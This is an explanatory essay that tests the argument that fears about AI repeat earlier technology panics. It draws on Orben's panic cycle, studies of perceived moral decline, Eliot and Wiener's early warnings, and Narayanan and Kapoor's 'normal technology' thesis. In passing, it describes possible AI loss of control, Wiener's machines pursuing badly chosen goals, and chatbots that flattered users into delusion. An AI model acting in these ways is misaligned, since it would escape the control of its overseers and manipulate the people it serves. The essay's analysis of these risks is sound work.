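# Have people always reacted to new technology in the same way, and does that tell us anything about AI risk?

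## What the "nothing is new" argument says

The "nothing is new" argument is a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Investors, columnists and think-tank writers argue that people feared earlier technologies, which turned out well, so present fears about AI deserve little weight. They usually say this in passing, and few defend it. If the argument is sound, governments and companies can spend much less on guarding against AI than the people giving the warnings would like, but those who rely on it mistakenly will skip precautions they need.

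Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, was not worried that AI might end in catastrophe when she spoke on a panel about its future in December 2024, DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). "Everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world," she said, and she called such fears quite typical in the history of technology. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a gentler version of this argument in November 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) grants that AI threatens to upend work and even thought, but calls history "a helpful guide" and concludes from it that technology makes lives better.

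Marie Boran put it more bluntly in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a September column for the Irish site TechCentral. She wrote that "some kind of unnecessary and overblown existential panic" has come with any new technology throughout human history. Her examples include 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a monster, and "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world. Another is "Frankenfood", a nickname for genetically modified food that an English professor coined in a 1992 letter to a newspaper. She predicted that in thirty years somebody will be writing a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s.

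### The argument in numbered steps

Remarks like these leave most of the reasoning unsaid. Philosophers have a standard remedy, which is to write the premises out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did so for three other arguments that circulate in the press, among them the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does today. They did not pin every premise on a named person. They wanted a plausible reconstruction of a line of thought, and the same treatment suits this one:

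1. People have always feared new technology.
2. Those fears were mostly wrong.
3. AI is like those earlier technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So fears about AI are probably wrong.

The conclusion includes the word "probably" because a past pattern can support it but not prove it. One earlier warning that came true does not refute the argument, since the premise is only that such warnings were mostly wrong. To refute it, a critic has to show either that the exceptions were common or that AI resembles the exceptions more than the rule.

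In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, gave the most sweeping version of the first premise, that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic". The term, from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, means a rapid rise in concern about a group or thing that people see as a threat to their society's values. This premise is famous, but the conclusion depends on it less than on the other two. If past fears were mistaken and AI resembles the things people feared, that would support the conclusion even if such fears had been only occasional. The first premise adds a rival explanation for the present alarm. If people take fright at everything new, widespread fear of AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

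The second premise depends on the track record of fears about technology, but its defenders sometimes cite other kinds of failed forecast. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies treats the alarm over AI as one more in a long line of panics, and holds that every earlier one was mistaken. He lists the famine that a magazine announced in 1964, the overpopulation scare of the early 1970s, peak oil and a forecast of pandemic deaths. Hardly any of these is a fear of a technology. They may show that gloomy forecasts in general do badly, but showing that fears of technology do badly would require a separate count. Lewis also accepts that one danger was real, nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe. A single exception is consistent with the claim that such fears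 are mostly wrong, but this one is awkward for the argument when the question is whether a technology could end civilisation.

Things can also turn out well because people acted on a warning. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, counts the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail at the end of 1999, among the apocalyptic warnings that came to nothing. But Pitcher, who worked on it in Britain's Cabinet Office, writes that nothing happened "because we were on top of it". The second premise needs fears that were mistaken, so a danger that people saw and fixed in time does not support it.

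Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and explaining it requires two terms from forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new case. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. An insurer who knows only that a new customer is eighteen will look up how often eighteen-year-olds crash. If the insurer then learns that he drives only on Sundays, it could look up Sunday drivers instead and get a different number. Calculating the two rates doesn't show which class is the right one to use.

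People can also choose which past cases to compare AI with. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start from a base rate of zero, because humanity has never died out, though it acknowledges that the past is a limited guide to the future. Others object to classing AI as a "technology". In the discussion of *the technology bucket error*, a post about that dispute, one commenter defended the broad class because nobody can test a machine that does not exist yet. The commenter compared this to a bone marrow transplant. Some versions of the treatment kill as many as 66 per cent of patients, but refusing it means certain death, and since patients cannot know beforehand whether they will survive, they have to rely on the figures for everyone. But the next transplant patient clearly belongs with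 the previous ones, who had the same operation, while people disagree about whether AI belongs with trains.

People who find "all technology" too loose a class often compare AI with general-purpose technologies instead, meaning technologies used across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity or computing. ("General-purpose AI" is a separate term for an AI system that can do many kinds of task.) Critics tend to reject the whole procedure of judging AI by a class of past technologies. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, lists this one under the heading "Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future" and judges that it stands on shaky ground. That verdict is unsurprising, because the survey sorts sceptics by the kind of mistake each is supposed to be making.

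Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, makes a narrower argument that is easy to confuse with this one. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reported Huang's response when the podcast host Ezra Klein asked him about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang said the figure had no grounding in research, and that the "track record" of people who predict doom from AI "is horrible". He was criticising one group of forecasters over a few years, and whether he is right doesn't depend on how many historical fears of technology were justified. Huang and Hinton also disagree less about the number than this exchange suggests, since Hinton had told CNN the month before that such estimates amount to a "wild guess".

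### Minds, societies and institutions

The numbered argument depends on the idea that people or institutions respond to new technology in essentially the same way in every period. A constancy claim is any statement of this kind. People who make the argument conflate three such claims.

One version is about how people perceive and feel. Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, gives it an evolutionary basis. An early human ancestor who heard a rustle in the grass on the African plains lost a little time if she mistook the wind for a predator, but she could be eaten if she mistook a predator for the wind. Because the second mistake did so much more harm, evolution favoured creatures that assumed the worst, and their descendants still find patterns and hidden enemies where there are none. On this account, a passenger looking at a locomotive in 1830 and an office worker looking at a chatbot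 are both quick to sense danger for the same reason. But the ancestor's caution was sensible, and Shermer's account explains why false alarms are common without settling whether the alarm about AI is false.

Another claim is about who raises alarms in a society and how those alarms spread. Boran draws on this claim when she cites George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who reported in 1999 that the volume of media coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear. The psychologist Amy Orben has described "technology panics", periods of intense public worry about a particular technology, as a repeating cycle.

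The third claim is about how institutions such as law, firms and states adapt. Pitcher relies on it when he says that "regulated free markets" can keep AI safe, as they could nuclear power stations. His column makes all three claims, and a reader could easily take them for one. The title attributes alarm to human nature, the text accuses people in the industry of reviving the scare whenever AI drops out of the news, and Pitcher uses nuclear regulation to reassure the reader.

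The claims about minds, societies and institutions are separate, since any one could be true while the other two are false. Suppose a town gets a new kind of boiler in 1850 and a new kind of battery in 2050. The townspeople might feel the same dread both times, even though a preacher spreads the alarm about the boiler and the battery's own designers spread it about the battery. If safety inspectors come promptly for the boiler but never for the battery, only the claim about minds is true. Or the people of 2050 might be so used to novelty that they feel no dread, while the local paper runs the same campaign both times to sell copies. If the inspectors still come only for the boiler, only the claim about societies is true. Or the inspectors might come promptly both times, even though the public was terrified of the boiler after a newspaper campaign and never thought about the battery. In that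 case, only the claim about institutions is true.

So evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others. Even if Shermer is right about the rustle in the grass, that is not evidence about how fast a parliament can write a law. Boran gives up part of the claim about societies. She notes that the loudest alarms over AI come from the people building it rather than from outside moralists, and calls this a genuinely new development. She keeps the rest of her case, which is consistent only because the claim about minds does not depend on who raises the alarm.

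The claim about institutions also supports a different conclusion, that the dangers could be real but regulators could deal with them, as happened with the Millennium Bug. This position is more modest than "don't panic", and it requires regulators to act.

### Which fears the argument is about

"AI risk" covers many possible harms, and people who use the argument seldom say which ones they mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, lists a range of them. The more familiar ones include lost jobs and weakened skills. Evidence published before December 2025 showed no effect on overall employment, but demand for early-career workers was falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing, and early signs suggested that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. The report also covers deliberate misuse.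 Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations, and several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

The most extreme scenario is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. As of February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. It also noted that some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think they are implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

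Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term along those lines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Skeptic magazine quotes. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if humanity survived. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term mainly for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that.

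The "nothing is new" argument may work for one of these harms and fail for another. Its evidence is strongest for jobs. Lewis can point to two centuries, from the Luddites onwards, in which machines took over human tasks, with a result that economists can measure: some jobs disappeared and more appeared. AI also takes over human tasks, so the likeness claimed in the third premise is at least plausible for jobs. The argument has far less evidence to draw on for extinction. On Lewis's own account, only one earlier technology had the potential to cause such a catastrophe, and the fear of that one was justified. Yet he dismisses both worries in the same short article for the same reason.

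Boran divides fears about AI in the opposite way to what the evidence would suggest. She finds worry about jobs reasonable, citing a survey in which 71 per cent of Irish respondents had it, but scorns the fear of killer machines. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) reverses the argument. People fear that AI will widen gaps in wealth and opportunity, and the writer sees no reason to expect otherwise, because the history of progress is full of such gaps. If AI resembles earlier technologies, as the piece assumes, we should expect it to do any harm they regularly did, which makes the fear more credible.

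*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on safety tests, incident statistics and expert assessments, found that real-world pressures from the most advanced AI were increasing, but that the strength of the evidence and the severity differ from risk to risk. A single verdict on "fears about AI" would have to average over these differences.

### Where the sides part

There are three main positions on these premises. Guo, Lewis and Boran hold that the fear of an AI catastrophe repeats earlier fears of technology and that people can discount it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to bring more change than they do, but he thinks it will spread as electricity did, through diffusion, the slow social process by which a technology comes into wide use, including changes to firms, laws and habits. That would leave time to adapt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher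 and former forecaster at the AI company OpenAI, is among those who think the past is a poor guide, chiefly because AI systems might take over the research that produces better AI systems. Earlier technologies such as trains and dynamos never began this process, which is called recursive self-improvement. Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* brought Narayanan and Kokotajlo together to look for common ground. The three camps disagree partly about history, including whether people and institutions have responded alike over time and how many of the earlier warnings proved right. They also disagree about how much a run of false alarms can prove about the next alarm, and about which comparisons between AI and earlier technologies hold.

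## The case that fear of new technology repeats itself

Past scares about new technology give little reason, on their own, to think that alarm over AI is more of the same. People who dismiss that alarm also need to identify a cause that existed in the age of radio and still exists today. Psychologists have proposed several. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a loop in which the public, politicians and researchers provoke one another each time a new technology becomes popular. Others have found habits of memory and judgement that may make the present look worse than the past to people in any period.

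### Radio and the children of the 1930s

Orben opens with household radio, citing figures from P. M. Dennis's history of the controversy. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 1.5 million in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. The first figure may be too low, since it implies a 250-fold increase in one year, but the later growth was still rapid. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and the children in them listened for one to three hours a day.

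Adults worried about the effects of so much radio listening. A writer in the New York Times wondered whether too much of it would make children ill, since they needed rest and could not live at "the jazz rate forever". In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She wrote that many of them took in these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that the children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health. This doesn't show that the dramas caused the harm, because anxious or sickly children may have spent more time by the radio. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if a radio play drew their children away from their phones.

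In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote that radio was only the latest thing to invade the home while parents were "unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless". Films, cars, telephones, sensational newspapers, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had all affected them similarly within recent memory. Although she saw this pattern, she argued in the same article that radio was worse than anything before it, because "no locks will keep this intruder out". She may have been right that radio was harder to keep out, since a parent can keep a paperback from a child more easily than a broadcast.

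### Orben's four stages

The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill for ever. Orben calls its first stage panic creation. She argues that most people are technological determinists, who assume that a new technology will reshape society and that people can do little to shape the technology. In one survey she cites, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Determinists expect a technology to have one big effect on everybody, good or bad, which helps explain why the early internet attracted both utopian and dystopian forecasts. Pessimistic forecasts spread when they seem to explain a trend that already worries people, as when critics blamed television for youth violence or social media for teenagers' poor mental health. They are also hard to refute, because believers can always say that the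 effects will appear in the long term.

Orben describes how the worry spreads using *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Stanley Cohen's 1972 book about the mods and rockers, two British youth groups. In a moral panic, people stereotype the group or thing they fear. Editors, religious leaders and politicians denounce it and propose remedies, until the worry disappears or fades from view. The people at the centre of such panics usually have little power, like children and immigrants, and the critics who fear for them seem immune to the danger themselves. Orben accepts this account of how people become so concerned, but says it leaves out much of the process, above all the politicians and scientists who have their own reasons for taking part. It therefore can't explain why a nearly identical panic follows when the next device arrives.

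Politicians come in at the stage she calls political outsourcing. Standing up to a technology company on behalf of children brings good headlines and can draw attention away from harder problems such as inequality. In 1954, when Americans were worried about juvenile delinquency, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to children's maladjustment. His work helped bring about legal restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem. Politicians also pass the search for answers to scientists by funding and commissioning research, then use the results selectively. An American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although important studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. A 1989 editorial in the journal Pediatrics warned against playing down television's influence "simply because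 the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research".

Scientists have reasons to accept the work, since studying a technology in the news brings grants and prestige. They then follow a pattern Orben calls wheel reinvention. They start by asking whether the device as a whole harms children as a whole. Preston asked this about radio and Wertham about comics, and later researchers asked whether video games cause aggression and whether smartphones cause depression. After some years, researchers ask better questions, such as which children are affected, by what content, and whether the device makes children unhappy or unhappy children turn to the device. When a new technology comes along, they go back to the crude question because they have no shared theory that would let them apply a finding about radio to phones. In 1951, one researcher was already complaining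 that "we seem to go through the same stages" with every new medium.

In the last stage, no progress and a new panic, the evidence arrives too late to guide policy. By then people have arranged their lives around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The panic usually ends when another technology becomes the new worry. People no longer worry about radio serials, for example, but few stopped because a study had settled the matter.

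Orben claims that societies keep reacting in the same way, though she doesn't present the cycle as wholly timeless. She mentions ancient Greek complaints about writing and eighteenth-century fears of novel-reading, anecdotes that historians might want to check. But she says that panics changed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, as people began to treat adolescence as a separate stage of life and scientists joined the debate. Nearly all her cases concern what children do in their spare time, so they closely resemble worry about teenagers who confide in chatbots but are much less like worry that engineers will lose control of an AI system.

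### Why the present looks worse than the past

Orben's loop depends on there being worried adults in each generation. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, tried to explain why there always seem to be some. They quote a London minister who complained in 1624 that "Youth were never more sawcie", and they trace similar laments back to 624 BCE. It seems unlikely that young people have been getting worse for more than 2,500 years, so something probably makes adults of every period think they are.

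In their first three studies, American adults compared children today with children when they themselves were young. In a sample of 1,824, people on average thought that children had become less respectful of their elders, and those who scored high on a measure of authoritarianism thought so more strongly. In a sample of 1,500, people on average thought that children enjoyed reading less than they used to, and well-read people thought so more strongly. The 134 people in a smaller study did not, on average, think that children had become less intelligent, but those who did well on a vocabulary test were more inclined to think so. These links were modest, with coefficients of 0.27 for respect, 0.23 for reading and 0.17 for intelligence. They were also specific to each trait. Authoritarians, for instance, were no more likely than others to think that children had become less intelligent, so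 the results don't come from a few people who dislike everything about the young.

Protzko and Schooler think that memory is part of the explanation. They suggest that adults who love books remember loving them as children, assume that their friends did too, and compare today's children with this flattering memory. To test this, they gave another 1,500 adults a quiz on authors' names and told them, at random, that they ranked in either the top or the bottom 15 per cent of the population. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children. That altered memory in turn made them less critical of children today, though the effect was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.009. The false score had no detectable effect on how people remembered their childhood friends, which does not fit well with the idea that they project themselves onto their whole generation. The researchers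 acknowledge that there must be other causes and that they cannot rule out some real declines.

Protzko has stated the claim that minds stay the same more boldly than those numbers suggest. In *Kids These Days*, a UC Santa Barbara news article about the research, he called the effect a mental trick that is "built into the way the mind works" and that every generation therefore falls for. The experiments tested only living Americans, so they show a bias that could have operated in 1624. The evidence that it did comes from the old complaints.

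Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people's morals were changing. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morals had declined. The year of the survey made no significant difference, so Americans were about as likely to report decline in the 1950s as in the 2010s. In 59 other countries, majorities reported decline on 86 per cent of 58 questions.

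Mastroianni and Gilbert measured how much decline people see by asking 698 Americans in 2020 to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from one to seven. The average rating was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. The drop from 2000 to 2020 was 0.71 standard deviations, fairly large by the standards of psychology.

Then they checked whether behaviour had in fact got worse. They found 107 survey questions about how people were behaving at the time, which nearly 4.5 million people had answered between 1965 and 2020. Respondents were asked, for example, whether they had been assaulted in the past year, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If morals had been falling for decades, the answers should have got worse. But the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation. People kept reporting a decline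 that their own descriptions of daily life did not support. The researchers concede that such answers are subjective, but a question about queues is hard to misread.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two familiar biases combine to produce the illusion of moral decline. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look good. If so, people should see no decline in the years before they were born, because they have no memories of them. In a study of 387 people, participants thought morals had held steady in the decades before their birth and had declined since, regardless of when they were born. The researchers say this makes their explanation a good candidate but does not prove it.

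These results are about morals, so using them to explain fear of machines assumes that the same illusion is involved. They also show that the bias has limits, because people who think the world is getting worse can still notice particular improvements. When pollsters asked Americans about the treatment of African Americans, 59 per cent said that it had improved.

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, asked about technology more directly. They gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 inventions and social changes and asked which were contributing to the decline of the young. Of the respondents, 73 per cent blamed social media and 54 per cent blamed smartphones, but only 5 per cent blamed radio and 2 per cent blamed novels. Respondents also ticked the things they had grown up with, and on average they were 56 per cent more likely to blame something they had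 not grown up with.

Unfamiliarity can't fully explain why people blame new technology, though, because 66 per cent of those who had grown up with social media still called it corrupting. The coefficient for growing up with an item fell from 0.09 to 0.04 once the researchers controlled for which item people were judging, so much of the raw gap exists because newer items are both less familiar and more widely blamed. The researchers also told respondents that children were in decline before asking them why. They doubt that this mattered, since it could not explain why the same person blamed some items but not others. They do accept that their evidence is largely correlational, because people who adopted a technology early probably already liked it.

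### Early fears of thinking machines

Fear of machines that think is older than the computer. George Eliot devoted a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) to it, which the online post *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints in full. Her narrator watches a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the bad ones, and imagines its descendants, including "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". His friend Trost tells him not to worry because machines are our slaves, mere extensions of our limbs, and will always need people to tend them.

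The narrator starts from Trost's own optimistic claim that better machines need less tending. Such machines, he argues, might one day repair themselves, find their own fuel and reproduce. Natural selection would then drive humans out, and the Earth would belong to beings "blind and deaf as the inmost rock" that did everything we do without being aware of any of it. Trost replies that people freed from drudgery will have endless higher work to do. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator says they are floating about in the air and nobody really holds them.

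*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the comfortable belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. His evidence was a set of checkers programs developed at IBM, which reviewed the record of past games and changed the weight they gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

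Wiener worried most that a machine might act so fast that its owners would understand what it was doing only after the damage was done. An off switch would be little help, because they wouldn't know when to use it. He also worried about badly chosen goals. Factory machines that aim only at maximum output may bankrupt the owner by making bottles nobody wants, and a machine that learns war from war games may win by the game's scoring even if the country is destroyed. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from play, published a refutation in the same journal, Science, later that year.

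Neither episode was a technology panic in Orben's sense, since neither gripped the general public, but their dates matter to the sceptics. A commenter on *AI Doomerism in 1879* argued that if a Victorian could anticipate the core of the case for AI doom, then the technical details of modern AI probably aren't what persuades people today. Their belief may rest on something more abstract, such as a feeling that artificial life is bad by default. Another commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this doesn't make the Wright brothers' engineering irrelevant. The first commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that an old argument might well show that disaster is possible, but that many people now call it probable, which needs more support.

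That demand is fair, but we can't tell from an idea's age whether anyone has met the demand. Trost's reassurance that machines are only tools is as old as the narrator's fear, so its age would make it equally suspect. Wiener was reasoning from a program that already existed and had surprised its maker.

### From a known bias to a correction

If people tend to be alarmed by anything new, it seems sensible to correct for that tendency, just as someone whose bathroom scales read two kilograms too heavy subtracts two kilograms. Advocates of the "nothing is new" argument propose treating public fear of AI in the same way. The Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old press alarms about new inventions, supports this argument with many examples. Grady and Castro base advice for governments on it in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written in 2023 for the think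 tank the Center for Data Innovation.

Grady and Castro's "tech panic cycle" also has four stages. At first only specialists know about the technology, and fears are low. Panic then rises as campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat one another's warnings. It subsides once ordinary people use the technology and find that the warnings were exaggerated. In the last stage, everyone moves on. They illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded music and film. In 1927 a German physician blamed jazz for tooth decay. In 1916 the British home secretary, Herbert Samuel, blamed the cinema for juvenile delinquency, but by 1932 he was telling Parliament that on the whole it prevented more crime than it caused. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the stage of rising panic. They advised lawmakers to pass no laws aimed directly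 at it until the final stage, and to limit any necessary rules to actual harms.

They weaken this advice by conceding that many past concerns were legitimate, and that a harm may have been a real risk even if it never arrived, because society and markets often adapted to reduce it. Their history of recorded music gives an example. American musicians feared for their living, and in 1942 their union stopped its members from making records. The union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Fear led to this bargain, and a government that had waited for everyone to calm down would have played no part in it.

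Another difficulty is knowing how much to correct for the bias. The psychological studies suggest the direction of people's bias, but they don't measure how far a particular warning about AI overstates the danger. They also tested members of the public on children and morals, rather than engineers on their own systems. Protzko and Schooler say that their findings should not necessarily allay fears about any particular technology, and that a truly dangerous one could still emerge. They hope that people who know about the bias will treat their first sense of danger as a feeling that might be wrong.

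Orben's history resembles Grady and Castro's, except in how the fear ends. Grady and Castro say people try the technology and learn that it is harmless, while Orben says a newer technology distracts them, often before anyone has found out whether the old fear was justified. She concludes that researchers and policymakers fail to learn from one panic to the next, which is compatible with some of the fears being correct. Orben writes that seriously harmful technologies may not have been invented yet, but that it is "just a matter of time until they are", and she wants researchers to be able to spot them quickly. She asks them to study particular uses of a technology by particular groups, and to build theories that still apply after the device is replaced.

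Orben also disagrees with Grady and Castro's advice that lawmakers wait until the panic is over. She relies on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, it is so much a part of everyday life that controlling it is difficult and expensive. On her account, lawmakers who wait will act when they have the least power to change anything. But she thinks banning technologies as a precaution goes too far, because it ignores their benefits. She suggests instead that expert panels could recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results so that governments can correct their mistakes.

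## The case that AI will spread and be absorbed like earlier technologies

Grady and Castro advised lawmakers to wait because they expect the fear of AI to fade. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that a powerful technology takes decades to transform an economy because people, firms and laws have to change first, and they expect the same of AI. If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and deal with them, even if nobody's fears are exaggerated.

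Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They contrast this category with the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They call AI normal to describe it today, to predict its near future, and to argue that people can and should keep control of it, as they do of other tools. The future they describe is, in their view, the median outcome, though they attach no probabilities to it. Their analysis leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

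### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion brings it into wide use. Different factors slow each stage, so rapid progress in the laboratory may take a long time to reach the economy.

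At the invention stage, researchers slow progress by herding around popular ideas. For decades they sidelined neural networks, the approach that now dominates AI. Publishing more papers may not help. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to gain attention in fields that publish more. This limit is the least convincing, given how fast AI has improved, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on it. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use.

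Innovation is slow because products have to be reliable. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within a few hours, and its mistakes harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill somebody.

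The best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. It points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and concludes that self-driving cars took so long because current AI learns much less than a person does from the same experience, which could change. This is a good reply about learning, but an examiner can pass a teenager after one short test because everyone knows roughly how teenagers drive. A new kind of driver would still have to build up a record on real roads, however quickly it learned.

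Adoption depends on people's habits. When Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the figures in 2025, OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Diffusion can be slower still, because it often requires many organisations to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems with not replacing it have become obvious.

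Safety concerns add to the delay where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The hospital software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on treatment that had already begun.

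In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan proposes a separate measure for each stage. Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, measure invention. Trials with working professionals measure innovation, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure diffusion. A model that passes the bar exam has therefore done well only on the first measure, because a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions. Narayanan also recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Radiology is instead projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

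### How factories took up electricity

The main historical example comes from "The Dynamo and the Computer," a 1990 paper by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. Economists were puzzled that businesses had been buying computers for years but national productivity statistics showed little benefit. David answered that electricity had looked just as disappointing at the same age.

*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) gives David's dates for electrification. The carbon-filament light bulb appeared in 1879 and Edison's generating stations in New York and London in 1881. Around 1900, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares reached half only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations, and electrification began to raise productivity growth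 at around the same time. In 1900 the light bulb was about as old as Intel's first memory chip (1969) and microprocessor (1970) were when David wrote.

The delay was due in large part to the design of factory buildings. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, and, as the History News Network explains, owners stacked the floors around it and used belts to drive all the machines at the same speed. The first owners to electrify kept this layout and replaced only the engine, so they gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the work.

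But an owner with a sound steam-age factory would have lost money by scrapping it. New factories also needed architects and electrical engineers who understood the new approach, and they had to work out the details in many industries and places. Workers in the redesigned factories had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently.

On this analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its engine but kept the belts. David published before American productivity took off later in the 1990s, and Pethokoukis says the boom made him look prescient, which counts in the analogy's favour. But AI runs on computers and networks that most firms already have, so few of them need to wait for a building to wear out, as factories did. Firms still need to reorganise their work, and nobody can predict from the history of electricity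 how long that will take.

### A long chain with many points of control

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and corrected readers who had taken "normal" to mean that there was nothing to worry about. They wrote that a long chain of causes connects an improvement in what AI can do to an effect on society. Somebody has to build a product, a firm has to buy it, and a manager has to trust it with a task. Because people can intervene at each of these points, they argued, the speed at which capabilities improve is less worrying. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, and they think it could not remove those by improving its own design.

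They don't think normal technologies are mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology itself. Most observers did not foresee how many people would take up AI companions, or the "AI psychosis" that some users developed with chatbots that flattered them. Meanwhile, the election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised. Kokotajlo gave another example, his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. It was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later conceded.

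They also aren't sceptics about what AI will be able to do. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), a post by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task in the economy that people can specify precisely enough. Narayanan expects humans to keep the work that nobody can specify, including deciding what to do next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on history for their confidence that people can control AI. Competing companies often cut corners on safety, as American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators did. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this ends when regulators make companies bear the costs of their own accidents. For AI they recommend familiar engineering methods, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what it needs. They think such methods can work even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems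 behave as people intend.

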